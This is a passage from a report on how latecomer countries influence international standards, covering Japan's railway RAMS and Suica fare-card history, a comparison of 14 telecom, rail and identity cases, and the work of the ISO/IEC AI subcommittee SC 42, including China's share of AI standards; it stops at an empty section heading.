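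## Japan's railways: advanced technology and a late start in the committees

Japan, whose manufacturer Kawasaki helped to build China's CRH2, pioneered high-speed rail. It opened its first Shinkansen line, between Tokyo and Osaka, in 1964, four decades before China ordered its first high-speed trains. Yet the international standard for showing that a railway system is reliable and safe, which the IEC adopted from Europe in 2002, included almost none of Japan's proposals.

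### A closed network with few written rules

Japan's transport ministry explains in *鉄道分野の国際標準化について* (MLIT, 2025) that European railways had to agree on common specifications because their trains cross borders, while Japan developed its own standards because its railways connect with no other country's. Japanese regulations also tend to state what a train must achieve and leave the method to the operator. Article 70 of the technical ordinance, for example, requires only that a car body be solid and strong enough to withstand operation. European rules refer to EN 15227, which sets out model collisions and limits a vehicle's average deceleration in them to 10 times the force of gravity over 30 milliseconds, or five times over 120 milliseconds.

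General rules work well among companies that know each other. *Efforts to utilize the RAMS standard by railway operators* (Hatano, Yatabe and colleagues, 2019) reports that Japanese railways had always shared their reliability and safety targets at home as tacit knowledge. A foreign buyer does not have that knowledge. MLIT concedes that a Japanese manufacturer may find it hard to explain to outsiders why its product is safe if the operator never wrote a detailed specification.

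### How EN 50126 became IEC 62278

RAMS stands for reliability, availability, maintainability and safety. CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards, published *EN 50126*, a standard for managing all four (CENELEC, 1999). It took effect internationally as IEC 62278 in October 2002. The standard divides the life of a railway system into 14 stages, from the first concept to disposal, and sets out what companies have to do and record at each one, but it does not limit the number of accidents or delays. Engineers list what could go wrong, estimate how often it might happen and how serious it would be, and place each hazard in a grid that shows which risks need reducing.

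Masayuki Matsumoto, an engineer at the railway company JR East, explains in *鉄道のRAMSを変える* (Matsumoto, 2013) that the standard covers almost any new or heavily modified equipment that affects safety. A Japanese supplier with decades of excellent service could therefore still lack the documents that a foreign buyer wanted.

Some Japanese engineers had a deeper objection. Mizuma (2008), in *都市交通における安全性に関する標準化の動向*, wrote that Japan regards railway safety as absolute, while Europe treats it much like safety in other industries, and feared that the European approach could lower Japan's standards. This fear seems exaggerated, because IEC 62278 lets railways decide which risks they will tolerate, and a railway can choose to tolerate very few. The cost of changing established working methods was a more realistic worry.

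### The agreements and the votes

Cooperation agreements make it easy for European standards to become international ones. ISO signed the Vienna Agreement with CEN, the general European standards committee, in 1991. The IEC and CENELEC signed the Dresden Agreement in 1996 and renewed it as the Frankfurt Agreement in 2016. To avoid doing the same work twice, the European and international bodies tell each other about new projects, agree which of them will lead, and can vote on the same draft at the same time. CENELEC can also offer the IEC a finished European standard as the basis for an international one.

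Standards pass between CENELEC and the IEC in both directions, and most CENELEC standards come from the IEC. In railways, however, Europe often wrote first because EU law gave it a reason to. The EU's railway laws set essential requirements, and a manufacturer that follows the relevant European standards is presumed to meet them. UNIFE, the European rail suppliers' association, notes in *International Standardisation* (2021) that under EU rules only CEN, CENELEC and ETSI can write standards with this effect. European companies therefore had to write a common text whether or not the IEC wanted one, and the agreements gave them a quick way to propose it as an international standard.

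Japan is not a member of CENELEC, so it could not join the early discussions. In November 2010 its national standards body asked whether Japanese experts could attend CENELEC meetings as observers, and CENELEC refused. By the time a European draft reaches the IEC, Europe's manufacturers and railways have already reached compromises that a Japanese amendment might upset.

Europe also has many votes. ISO's subcommittee on railway infrastructure has 24 participating members, according to ISO. An enquiry draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it, so if all 24 members vote and nobody else does, seven can defeat it. CEN and CENELEC each have 34 national members. They don't have to vote together at ISO or the IEC, but they must all adopt European standards at home, so each has a reason to prefer international standards that match. Japan needs at least some European support for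 almost any railway proposal.

Matsumoto mostly blames Japan itself for its 2002 defeat. At the time, Japanese railways took little interest in international standards, and their delegates had too little experience to have much influence. This explanation is probably right, because Japan later won over European experts even though neither the agreements nor the number of votes had changed.

### Suica and the standard that was nearly finished

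While the IEC was working on RAMS, JR East had to defend its choice of fare card. Its researchers had begun studying contactless cards in 1987. About 15 million people a day used its trains in greater Tokyo, and the gates had to keep up with the rush hour. The researchers wanted the card and gate to exchange data in no more than 200 milliseconds, and they wanted the gate to write to the card so the gate would not have to consult a central computer for each passenger.

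JR East's project to develop the Suica card nearly stopped several times. In 1990 the company began installing gates for magnetic tickets, and one supplier threatened to drop its research because it expected no market for ten years. According to Takai's *ICカード出改札システム“Suica”開発記*, managers told the team to continue the work quietly and not to let anyone else set the de facto standard. The cards failed more than 20 times as often as magnetic tickets in the first field trial, in 1994, and about four times as often in the second. One executive said his card worked once in five attempts. For the third trial, in 1997, the engineers removed the battery, powered the card by radio from the gate, and asked passengers to touch the card to the reader instead of waving it nearby. The cards then worked at least as well as magnetic tickets.

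JR East invited bids in 2000. Sony won in June with an offer of 2.8 billion yen, and Motorola asked the government to make JR East reopen the bidding (*Motorola disputes train ticket machine contract bidding*, The Japan Times, 2000). Sony's chip, FeliCa, did not follow ISO/IEC 14443, the contactless card standard then in preparation. The standard covers two kinds of radio signal, Type A and Type B, and Sony had tried and failed to have its own added. JR East considered the cards then under discussion at ISO too slow for its gates.

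Motorola's complaint relied on the WTO's Agreement on Government Procurement, which requires the public bodies it covers to base their technical specifications on international standards where appropriate. JR East was on Japan's list of covered buyers. The agreement also requires each member to have a procedure for supplier complaints, so Motorola went to a Japanese review board, not a WTO panel. *Major WTO Dispute Cases Concerning Government Procurement*, by former WTO Appellate Body member Matsushita, explains that the board rejected the complaint because the agreement applies only to international standards that already exist, and ISO was still developing its standard.

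JR East therefore won partly because of timing. ISO and IEC published the main parts of 14443 in 2001, the year that Suica, the new card, went into service. If the standard had been ready before the tender, JR East would have had to argue that it was inappropriate for crowded Japanese stations. Its trials gave it a good case, but the outcome would have been less certain. An international standard written mostly by others could in principle stop a Japanese railway from choosing a Japanese product.

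It is less clear how much this lesson changed what the railways did. In *鉄道国際規格センターの活動と最近の国際規格審議の状況*, Haga (2021) attributes Japan's later investment in railway standards to WTO rules and Europe's success in turning its standards into international ones, and does not mention Suica.

Suica succeeded without ISO's approval. It opened at 424 stations in November 2001. By October 2023 JR East had issued about 100 million cards, which passengers could use at 5,000 stations across the country (Hama 2023, *Suica事業の取組み*). Unlike the phone buyers who avoided TD-SCDMA, passengers liked the product. FeliCa's signal also entered an international standard by another route. In 2004 ISO and IEC included it in a new standard for near-field communication (NFC), the short-range radio link in many phones. By 2017 the NFC Forum, the industry's association, was promoting Suica's phone version as an NFC service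 in *East Japan Railway*.

FeliCa spread much less abroad. Hong Kong's Octopus card had used it since 1997, but Singapore, an early customer, later moved to cards that follow ISO/IEC 14443. Although FeliCa gave Japanese passengers a fast and reliable card, Sony won only a small part of the world market for fare cards.

### One centre for railway standards

Japan's early tactics were defensive. In the IEC's work on urban railways, its delegates tried to limit a standard on train control to the minimum functions. They proposed that another standard, on driverless trains, should only describe the systems that different countries used, so that Japan's would be included. Mizuma reported some success with this approach, but noted that Japan still had to start proposing its own technology.

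In June 2008 a government advisory council called for a more organised effort. The Railway Technical Research Institute (RTRI), the research body that serves Japan's railway companies, opened its Railway International Standards Center in April 2010. Until then, the work of following the committees had been divided among separate organisations. The centre brought together manufacturers, operators and officials, and by 2021 it was preparing Japan's positions for six ISO and IEC committees and subcommittees.

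Until 2012, ISO had no general railway committee. Its steel committee dealt with wheels and axles, for example, and its acoustics committee with noise inside trains. Germany and France proposed a single committee in November 2011, and ISO set up TC 269 in July 2012. Germany took the secretariat, according to ISO (2013). Nishie (2019), in *International standardization strategy for railway applications*, points out that the IEC's railway committee, TC 9, is 88 years older, dating from 1924.

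Japan did not found the committee, but it had its new centre in place when the leadership posts opened. Yuji Nishie, formerly of RTRI, was chair by 2017, and another RTRI expert held the post in April 2025. Japan also runs the secretariat of the subcommittee on operations and services, which ISO created in 2016 and which met in Berlin in June 2026, according to ISO. The secretariat may be more useful than the chair, since chairs cannot vote. In December 2025 the UIC elected Yuji Fukasawa, the chairman of JR East, to lead it in 2026 and 2027, as reported in Railway Supply's *UIC chair appointment confirmed for 2026-27 term*. His UIC position is prestigious but involves little drafting of standards.

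### Returning to the RAMS standard

Japan applied what it had learned to RAMS, and this time its engineers started early. Around 2008 Japan found out that CENELEC was revising EN 50126, and it expected the new version to reach the IEC under the Dresden Agreement. In 2010 JR East met the German and French national railways and Siemens to discuss the revision, and Japanese researchers presented their ideas at a conference in Germany.

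Japan chose to address a gap that other railways could recognise. IEC 62278 covered safety in detail but contained much less on availability, meaning whether equipment works when the railway needs it. Japanese operators wanted to judge a fault by its effect on passengers. A ten-minute signalling fault at a busy Tokyo junction at 8 a.m. delays far more people than one on a rural line at midday, though the equipment is unavailable for the same length of time.

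In October 2012, at a meeting in Oslo, TC 9 agreed to set up a group to study an addition on this subject and put Matsumoto in charge. Eighteen experts from eight European and Asian countries joined. At the first meeting, in April 2013, hardly anyone opposed the basic idea, and members mainly discussed how to proceed. Japan, which had not been able to attend CENELEC's meetings, could set the agenda in a group it led.

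Japan had hoped for a central role in the revision, but the outcome was more modest. The IEC published an additional part on reliability and availability, IEC TR 62278-4, as a technical report, which gives information but sets no requirements. In 2025 the IEC replaced the 2002 standard with two new parts, IEC 62278-1 and 62278-2. CENELEC had divided EN 50126 in the same way in 2017, so Europe probably supplied the basic text again. MLIT credited Japanese engineers with getting some Japanese practices into the RAMS work, but it did so when giving them awards in March 2026.

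Japan has had clearer success with individual products. In 2024 the IEC published a Japanese-led standard for the lithium-ion batteries that supply a train's auxiliary power, according to RTRI's *Japan-Led International Standard on Lithium-Ion Batteries for Auxiliary Power Supply Systems*. Japanese experts also contributed heavily to a 2024 standard on preventing trains from interfering with the equipment that detects them. Others worked on a standard for hydrogen trains, which had reached its final draft by April 2025, according to RTRI's slides, *鉄道関係の国際標準化に関する取り組み* (2025). New subjects such as batteries and hydrogen suit a latecomer because Europe has fewer finished standards to offer.

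China faced the opposite situation when it proposed a standard for heavy track-maintenance machines in 2019. Europe already had a series of standards for them, structured differently, and two years later experts were still discussing how to reconcile the two. Even a country with China's experience of building railways has to deal with any existing European text.

### Contracts won and lost

MLIT's aim in standards work is to help Japanese companies win and carry out projects abroad. The main high-speed and intercity projects for which Japan competed give only limited support to the idea that committee posts and standards lead to contracts.

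| Project | Decision | Result for Japan | Technical basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan high-speed line | 2000 | Won the trains and core systems | Mixture of Japanese and European |
| High-speed trains for south-east England | 2005 | Hitachi won | British and European rules |
| Britain's Intercity Express trains | 2012 | Hitachi won | British and European rules |
| Jakarta–Bandung | 2015 | Lost to China | Chinese |
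| Mumbai–Ahmedabad | 2015 | Won, with a Japanese loan | Japanese line design, European signalling |

Japan won the first two contracts before its standards centre existed, and Hitachi won both British orders by building trains to standards set by others. Indonesia chose China mainly because of the financing. In India, Japan offered a 50-year loan at 0.1 per cent interest and a design based on the Shinkansen. Despite this offer and Japan's place in the committees, the Indian railway company gave the signalling contract in 2025 to a consortium that included Siemens, which will install the European train control system instead of Japanese technology.

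MLIT's *鉄道技術標準化ビジネスプラン* (2025), a plan for railway standards, says that Japan has become more prominent in international meetings but could not start some projects on time because other countries did not agree. Local regulations and foreign consultants, who often write the buyer's specification, still limit exports. An earlier version of the plan said that Japan lacked the people to get its technology into those specifications. Some international standards that Japan helped to develop also lack the national counterparts that its own railways need.

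Japan also set up an office to certify that railway products meet international standards, so that manufacturers would not have to rely on foreign assessors. By the 2025 plan, it had completed 63 reviews, counting each standard separately, but only three of them in the latest year, according to MLIT's supporting data. The ministry worries that demand is too unsteady to keep the service going.

In 2015 Hitachi bought the Italian train maker AnsaldoBreda and a controlling stake in the signalling company Ansaldo STS. Engineers at an Italian company can take part in CEN and CENELEC through Italy's national bodies, so Hitachi now has access to the European discussions that Japan's official delegates could not attend even as observers.

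## What the cases share and where they differ

Hitachi bought its way into Europe's railway committees, Indian engineers gave away software, and China lent Indonesia the money for a railway built to Chinese standards. The methods differ, but nearly all these efforts began with foreign technology. The table compares 14 of them. "First adoption" is the year in which the country took up the foreign standard or technology that its own work later followed or challenged. The interval runs from that year to the first lasting use abroad. Where the table dates that use "by" a certain year, the interval is a maximum.

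| Case | First adoption | First serious proposal | First lasting use abroad | Years between | Main tactic | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: WIPI phone software | By 2003 | By 2003, at home only | None | – | Compulsory national platform | Home market only |
| South Korea: T-DMB mobile television | 2002 | 2004 | None | – | Extension of a European standard | Home market only |
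| South Korea: WiBro | 1991 | 2004 | By 2010 | 19 | Joint text at IEEE | Merged, then abandoned |
| South Korea: Samsung and LG in 3GPP | 1991 | 2000s | By 2011 | 20 | Company engineers in a shared standard | Adopted worldwide |
| China: TD-SCDMA | 1993 | 1998 | None | – | Own 3G standard, with Siemens | Home market only |
| China: TD-LTE | 1993 | Mid-2000s | By 2013 | 20 | One mode of a shared standard | Merged |
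| China: polar codes in 5G | 1993 | 2016 | 2019 | 26 | Company engineers in a shared standard | Adopted worldwide |
| China: WAPI | By 2001 | 2004 | None | – | Compulsory standard with a secret cipher | Rejected |
| China: facial recognition | By 2013 | 2017 | None | – | Proposal to the ITU | Rejected |
| China: high-speed rail | 2004 | About 2018 | 2015 | 11 | Contracts and loans, then committees | Adopted in some countries |
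| India: 5Gi | 1990s | 2017 | Unclear | – | ITU approval, then bargaining with 3GPP | Merged |
| India: MOSIP | 2009 | 2019 | By 2022 | 13 | Free software | Adopted in some countries |
| Japan: FeliCa fare cards | None | By 2000 | 1997 | – | Product first | Rejected for cards, merged into NFC |
| Japan: RAMS railway standard | 2002 | 2012 | Unclear | – | Addition to a European text | Merged in part |

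Latecomers whose work found users abroad took 11 to 26 years to find them. Four proposals (T-DMB, TD-SCDMA, WAPI and the facial recognition draft) came within about five years of adoption, and none lasted outside the home market. When a proposal came ten or more years after adoption, at least part of it entered a shared standard or found foreign users.

The pattern is uncertain because it depends partly on which starting dates are chosen. South Korea's first mobile networks used AMPS, an American analogue standard, according to *The Significance of Government's Role in Technology Standardization*, so its starting date could be earlier than 1991. The later proposals were also of a different kind, since most of them added to a text that other countries were already using. This change of tactic may have mattered more than the wait that preceded it.

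Ernst, Lee and Kwak (2014), in *Standards, innovation, and latecomer economic development*, explain that latecomers start slowly because their firms usually begin as contract manufacturers or fast followers, without core technology of their own to contribute. They argue that latecomers should judge their standards projects by how much their engineers learn. TD-SCDMA did better by that measure than its lack of foreign users implies. The measure makes sense for a government deciding whether to try again, but almost any failed project would pass it.

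### Home market, technical skill and state direction

A large home market gives a government bargaining power, and China used its market to get WAPI into phones and to obtain high-speed train technology from foreign manufacturers. But the market did not win China votes or customers abroad. WAPI lost its ballot, and hardly anyone outside China used TD-SCDMA. South Korea shows that a large home market isn't necessary either, since Samsung and LG became leading contributors to 5G from a much smaller country.

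Passalacqua's doctoral thesis, *Power Shifts in International Standardization* (2023), tests market size against three other explanations for leadership. It covers China, Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States in 3G, 4G and 5G, which makes 18 cases. Passalacqua scored each case from 0 to 1 on innovation, the size of its information and communications industry, government support for standards work, and whether its standards system mixed public and private bodies as 3GPP and the ITU do. Passalacqua then used qualitative comparative analysis to look for conditions that leading countries share. A condition is necessary if all the leaders have it, and sufficient if all the countries that have it lead. Because the scores are graded, the fit is a matter of degree, and Passalacqua looked for at least 0.9.

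No condition reached that level by itself. The four scored between 0.7 and 0.83 as necessary conditions, and industrial size came closest to being sufficient, with 0.87. Combinations did better. Innovation, size and a mixed public-private system together fit Europe in all three generations, Japan in 3G and China in 5G. The United States led in all three with innovation and size but little government support for standards work. China's 4G effort fits neither description, because it combined a large industry and an active government with weaker innovation and a state-driven standards system. No combination covers South Korea, which Passalacqua counts among the new leaders.

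The thesis is the most systematic test of the telecom cases, though its results depend on where Passalacqua set the cutoffs between high and low scores. The figures for industrial size cover 2005 to 2016, while the 5G cases run from 2016 to 2020. Passalacqua measured leadership partly by patents, contributions and posts. The thesis also treats companies as extensions of their home countries. That assumption fits state-owned Datang better than Samsung, whose officials in 3GPP include an engineer in Beijing.

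Technical skill comes closer to being a requirement. Few, if any, of the 14 cases show a weak industry writing a standard that others chose to use. But skill was not enough for Japan's railways in the first RAMS standard, or for China's facial recognition companies at the ITU.

Clingendael gives more weight to the state, arguing that close government involvement gives China a coherent strategy and lets it direct subsidies to standards bodies and companies. WAPI is the clearest counterexample. The government backed it throughout, but coordination at home did not overcome foreign voters' objections to the standard's secrecy. South Korea's WiBro also had state support, but the service closed in December 2018.

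Governments did better as customers than as sponsors. China's railway ministry and India's identity authority could both set terms because suppliers wanted the business. In both cases the state had a use for the technology and would have suffered if it had failed.

### Foreign partners and timing

*Government coordination of conflicting interests in standardisation* (Kwak, Lee and Fomin, 2011) compared five Chinese and South Korean projects. Four were mobile technologies, including WIPI, WAPI and TD-SCDMA, and the fifth was AVS, a Chinese standard for compressing video. Two of the researchers separately rated the length and intensity of the conflicts over each project, then discussed their differences. The researchers concluded that coordination with foreign players affected a project's path and consequences more than coordination with domestic ones did.

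The later cases are mostly consistent. No foreign company signed the facial recognition proposals, and European governments stopped them. Foreign companies also helped write the standard that included TD-LTE and polar codes, and they needed to sell products based on it. However, the researchers probably knew most of the projects' outcomes when they rated the conflicts, and with only five cases, the pattern could easily be coincidence.

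Foreign partners also help explain why a standard is approved more than whether it is used. Siemens helped TD-SCDMA win a place among the ITU's 3G standards, but foreign operators still did not buy it. Even approval does not always require a foreign partner. India's 5Gi had no major foreign company behind it, yet 3GPP absorbed its main changes, which were small enough to accept easily.

Another common explanation is that a new generation of technology gives newcomers an opening because everyone has to design new equipment. China's entry into 3G and Japan's recent work on train batteries and hydrogen both fit this explanation.

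WiBro does not fit this explanation. It reached the market before LTE but lost to it because LTE was an upgrade of networks that most operators already owned. A newcomer therefore gains less from a new generation if the established companies can move their customers to it. WAPI was also early, whereas 5Gi arrived late and still got its changes into 3GPP's specifications.

### How well national bodies fit the international ones

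*Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) explains influence over international standards by how countries organise standard-setting at home, rather than by their power. ISO and IEC texts become harder to change at every stage, so a company needs to hear about a new standard early, and its country has to agree on a position. Most European countries have a single national standards body, organised much like ISO, which passes news down to companies and collects their views. The United States has several hundred standards organisations, which compete with one another, earn money from selling their own standards and share information only with their members. Büthe and Mattli therefore expected European companies to have more influence than American ones, although the United States and Europe are about equally powerful.

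They tested the idea in 2001 and 2002 by surveying standards managers in Germany, Spain, Sweden, Britain and the United States. They received 1,385 responses from five industries, including chemicals, medical devices and steel.

| Survey result | American companies | European companies |
|---|---|---|
| Want standards developed "first and foremost" at the international level | 52% | 93% |
| Typically know of a new ISO or IEC standard by the public enquiry | Under 70% | 83% |
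| Say (early) involvement is important or very important for influence | 73% | 79% |
| Sometimes or often ask their national standards body for help | 13% | 38% |
| Sometimes or often ask a government department for help | 9% | 14% |

European companies took part more often than American ones, even after Büthe and Mattli allowed for exports, company size and the cost of switching. First drafts of standards also differed more from American companies' existing practice. Büthe and Mattli concluded that state power is at best a poor substitute for a good fit between national and international institutions.

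The WAPI ballot contradicts the argument that a single national standards body gives a country more influence over international standards. China had one national body and a clear national position, yet it lost to IEEE, one of America's competing standards organisations. Japan's national body also had the kind of structure that should have helped, but Japan failed to influence the IEC's 2002 railway standard.

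Japan's experience supports the more basic claim that early involvement matters, since its delegates did better on RAMS once they joined the work earlier. Companies can also get early information without a well-organized national system, as Samsung and Huawei do by sending engineers to 3GPP. The survey asked mainly about older industries in rich countries, so its results may not apply to telecoms or to latecomers.

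### What the larger data sets add

Statistical studies cover more countries than case studies can, but they mostly measure how active countries are. Alshadafan (2023), in *Governance and Inclusiveness of International Standard-Setting*, counted the votes each IEC member cast per year from 2000 to 2018. The analysis covers 1,143 combinations of country and year and compares income per head, exports of electrical goods, population, democracy and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

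Income and electrical exports both predict how much a country votes. In the full model, a country with twice the income per head casts about 44 per cent more votes, other things being equal (2^0.53 ≈ 1.44), while one with twice the electrical exports casts only about 5 per cent more (2^0.066 ≈ 1.05). Alshadafan stresses industrial strength, but wealth looks much more important in these figures, at least for participation. China, India and Pakistan are exceptions, since they take part in IEC committees about as actively as rich countries.

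Alshadafan also found that the IEC's efforts to include poorer countries had little effect. Middle-income countries gained nine committee secretariats between 2000 and 2022, while high-income countries still held 168. China had become one of the most active members, though less so in roles that demand more technical capability, and Western countries and Japan still dominated. P-members have a duty to vote, so the number of votes a country casts mainly reflects how many committees it has joined and how diligently it votes, not whose text was adopted.

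*The Politics of International Standardization* (Bjørkholt, 2025) looked for political influence on ISO's work from 2004 to 2021. One test compared how many pages of a standard each committee produced per day. Committees worked more slowly when their members charged each other high tariffs and faster when more of their members were military allies. Only these two of the nine measures of economic and political distance were statistically significant, so the evidence that rivalry slows committees is suggestive at best.

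The other test compared the wording of countries' patents with the wording of ISO standards published a year later. The match was closer for general-purpose technologies, which many industries use, such as electronics and telecommunications. Bjørkholt takes this as a sign that states push their own technology hardest where it could spread furthest, and gives AI as an example of a general-purpose technology. The difference was small, about 0.009 on a measure that ranged from 0.12 to 0.3. Patents and standards in the same field may also share vocabulary without anyone having pushed the patented technology into the standards.

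### What 14 cases cannot settle

Six explanations, each present or absent, give 64 possible combinations, and the 14 cases can cover at most 14 of them. Many pairs of explanations also appear together, so it is difficult to separate, for instance, the effect of China's market from that of its government. Six of the cases are Chinese, from four industries, and some of these cases are linked. The engineers who took TD-SCDMA through the ITU and 3GPP gave later Chinese proposals a head start.

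The selection of cases is also lopsided. WAPI is famous because it caused a trade dispute, while scholars overlook a Brazilian or Turkish engineer's improvement to a standard for water pipes. *The decision and process of standard-setting in a catch up strategy*, a working paper on China and South Korea, called them the only latecomers that had set standards successfully. Researchers who start from that belief will keep returning to the same countries. The famous cases probably exaggerate how much conflict standards work involves and how often it fails, because they leave out small technical contributions that nobody opposed.

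### Rules of thumb for AI

The cases still support some expectations about AI standards that events could prove wrong.

1. Changes to a shared text spread further than rival texts. WIPI, TD-SCDMA and WAPI competed with foreign technology and found no lasting users abroad, while TD-LTE, polar codes and 5Gi's changes all entered a common standard. No national AI standard that competes with a published ISO/IEC one should be in official use in ten foreign countries within five years of its publication.

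2. Where countries vote, a contested new text needs support from a country whose companies sell the rival product. TD-SCDMA had Siemens, while WAPI and the facial recognition draft had nobody comparable. An AI proposal without such support should fail or shrink to a minor amendment. 5Gi is already close to being an exception, though nearly all of its text came from 3GPP.

3. Official approval says little about use. The ITU approved T-DMB, TD-SCDMA, WiBro and 5Gi, and none of them has many users abroad today. If no foreign law, regulator or large buyer refers to an AI standard within three years of publication, few foreign companies should be following it, however many countries voted for it.

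4. Suppliers follow a buyer's rules where they exist and bring their own where they don't. Chinese contractors accepted European signalling in Hungary and installed Chinese signalling in Indonesia. Chinese AI companies should therefore follow European standards in the EU, and Chinese standards should appear first in contracts with countries that have no AI law. The rule fails if suppliers in those countries mostly use ISO/IEC texts instead.

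5. Influence takes at least ten years. A country that starts adopting other countries' AI standards in 2026 should not have a text of its own in routine use abroad before 2036. This is the rule most likely to fail, because software spreads faster than trains or radio networks. MOSIP's scanner interface had foreign users within about three years of its first version, although India had by then spent a decade building Aadhaar.

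## Who writes the international AI standards in SC 42

China, India, South Korea and Singapore all have texts in progress in SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee for artificial intelligence, so its work is an early test of these expectations. JTC 1 created SC 42 at a meeting in Vladivostok in 2017, and the subcommittee first met in Beijing in April 2018. From the start, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) has run the secretariat and Wael William Diab, also from the United States, has been chair. His current term ends in December 2027, according to ISO.

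By September 2025, SC 42 had 75 member countries, 49 of them participating members (P-members). It had published 40 documents and was working on 61 more. More than 800 experts take part, and about 250 attend each of the two plenary meetings a year, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). Five working groups write most of the texts, and six joint groups share work with other committees.

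| Group | Subject | Convenors' countries |
|---|---|---|
| WG 1 | Foundational standards | Ireland |
| WG 2 | Data | United States, then China |
| WG 3 | Trustworthiness | Ireland |
| WG 4 | Use cases and applications | Japan |
| WG 5 | Computational approaches | China |
| JWG 2 | Testing | Britain |
| JWG 3 | Health | Japan |
| JWG 4 | Functional safety | Italy |
| JWG 5 | Natural language processing | France, South Africa |
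| JWG 6 | Certification schemes | Switzerland, Australia |
| JWG 7 | Financial systems | Ireland, United States |

The data group probably changed convenors in late 2025. The September business plan still lists an American, but by December the convenor was Chinese, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025).

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the people who audit against it

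SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures by which an organisation controls the AI it builds or uses. SC 42 approved the project in October 2020, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), and ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023. It has the same layout as ISO's standards for quality management and information security, so a company that already follows those can extend its existing procedures to cover AI.

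The organisation first decides which of its AI activities the management system will cover. Managers set a policy and assign responsibilities. Staff then assess the risks of each AI system, including its effects on individuals and society, and choose measures to reduce them. They compare these measures with a list of 38 controls in an annex, on subjects such as data, documentation and suppliers, and explain in writing why they use or omit each one. Later the organisation audits itself, managers review the results, and staff correct what went wrong before the cycle starts again.

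An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets these requirements. Anthropic, for example, announced its certificate in January 2025. Two companion standards followed that year. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing how an AI system affects people, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for the certifiers, who need to know enough about AI to judge the evidence they are shown.

ISO/IEC 42001 does not set a performance level for AI systems. Suppose a bank's loan model wrongly rejects 8 per cent of creditworthy applicants from one group and 4 per cent from another. The bank must assess this risk and decide how to respond, but the standard sets no maximum gap. If managers reduce the gap to 3 points, record why they accept the rest and keep monitoring it, the bank can pass its audit. A certificate is therefore good evidence that a company has organised its work on risk, but much weaker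 evidence that its products are safe.

### A risk guide that Europe and China both use

ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, covers risk management in more detail, applying ISO's general method to AI. An organisation defines the context and the risks it will accept, then looks for things that could go wrong, such as training data that do not resemble the people the system will judge. It estimates how likely and how serious each problem is, decides which to treat, and checks whether the treatment works. The standard is guidance, so organisations cannot be certified against it.

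Europe nevertheless adopted it as a European standard in 2024, and China drew on it, without adopting it, for a national standard on AI risk management, GB/T 46347, according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026). The Chinese standard keeps the general process but adds a scoring system that grades organisations from an initial level to an optimised one, and also uses a Chinese framework on AI safety. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) has announced trial assessments in software, internet services, finance and defence. SESEC expects large Chinese customers to request such assessments from European companies, even though the standard is voluntary.

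Peter Deussen, a German expert, was project editor of ISO/IEC 23894 and later of ISO/IEC 42005. One guide that both European and Chinese standards writers build on is stronger evidence of influence than many proposals.

### What China's 78 AI standards include

On 24 November 2026, China's State Administration for Market Regulation said the country had led the development of 78 international standards on AI. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) divides them into 29 foundational standards, on subjects such as data and security, and 49 for particular sectors, such as manufacturing and cities. SC 42 is only one of the many ISO and IEC committees included in the total.

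The official figure does not separate published standards from projects. People's Daily's *中国牵头的AI标准，海外用起来了吗？* (2026), an article on whether anyone abroad uses these standards, gives examples of both. Standards on predictive maintenance and on managing water systems have been published, while a guide to smart warehousing and a text on using AI to run cities are approved projects. Some examples, such as a data framework for digital models of cities, count as AI only in a broad sense. Others clearly qualify, such as ISO 19178-1, a standard for describing the data used to train AI on images of the Earth. A Wuhan University professor led that standard, according to the university's *WHU professor leads drafting of world's first geographic AI standard* (2025).

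SESEC's December 2025 report lists the Chinese-led texts in SC 42 by number. Of the 11, six had been published and five were in progress.

| Text | Subject | Type | Status in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR 24372 | Overview of computational approaches | Technical report | Published 2021 |
| TS 4213 | Measuring how well AI classifies things | Technical specification | Published 2022 |
| TR 17903 | Overview of machine learning hardware | Technical report | Published 2024 |
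| TS 8200 | Controllability of automated AI systems | Technical specification | Published 2024 |
| 5392 | Reference architecture for knowledge engineering | International standard | Published 2024 |
| 5259-4 | Process for managing data quality | International standard | Published 2024 |
| 4213 | Wider replacement for TS 4213 | International standard | In progress |
| 25623 | Describing machine learning models | International standard | In progress |
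| 25872-1 | Adding knowledge to pretrained models | International standard | In progress |
| TS 25568 | Risks of generative AI | Technical specification | In progress |
| TS 42112 | Efficient training of models | Technical specification | In progress |

China had led about 15 per cent of SC 42's published documents (6 of 40) and 8 per cent of those in progress (5 of 61). Only two of the six published documents were full international standards, and two were technical reports, which set no requirements. The remaining 18 or so of the 29 foundational standards must come from other committees or have started in 2026. People's Daily mentions several on how people interact with machines, including projects on eye movements and muscle signals that China registered in July 2026 and that are still preliminary.

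Two other official figures depend on what is counted. People's Daily reports 155 Chinese registrations in SC 42, but the Chinese term means that a person is counted once for each group they join. SESEC put the number of people at just over 100, about an eighth of all SC 42 experts. People's Daily also says that Chinese experts convene two of the five working groups, or 40 per cent. That is correct for the main groups, but none of the listed convenors of the six joint groups was Chinese, so the share falls to 2 of 11 if those groups are included.

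### China's larger programme at home

CESI runs the secretariat of SAC/TC28/SC42, the Chinese committee that mirrors SC 42. In July 2025 the committee had 27 working groups, 62 expert members and 602 member companies, according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting* (2025). Its national programme is much larger than its international one. By December 2025 China had planned 344 national and sector standards for AI, up from 280 in July. The new ones include a series of guides on how AI agents identify and communicate with one another, which SESEC heard the committee may later turn into voluntary or even mandatory standards.

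The Chinese government's 2024 guidelines called for at least 50 new national and sector standards by 2026, but for participation in only 20 international ones. Chinese companies seem to want more international participation than that. Huawei reported on the work in SC 42 at a meeting in Beijing in April 2026, which Alibaba, Xiaomi, SenseTime and ZTE also attended. Participants complained that Chinese AI companies expanding abroad were poorly prepared for foreign rules and standards.

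### Data quality and the claim of European adoption

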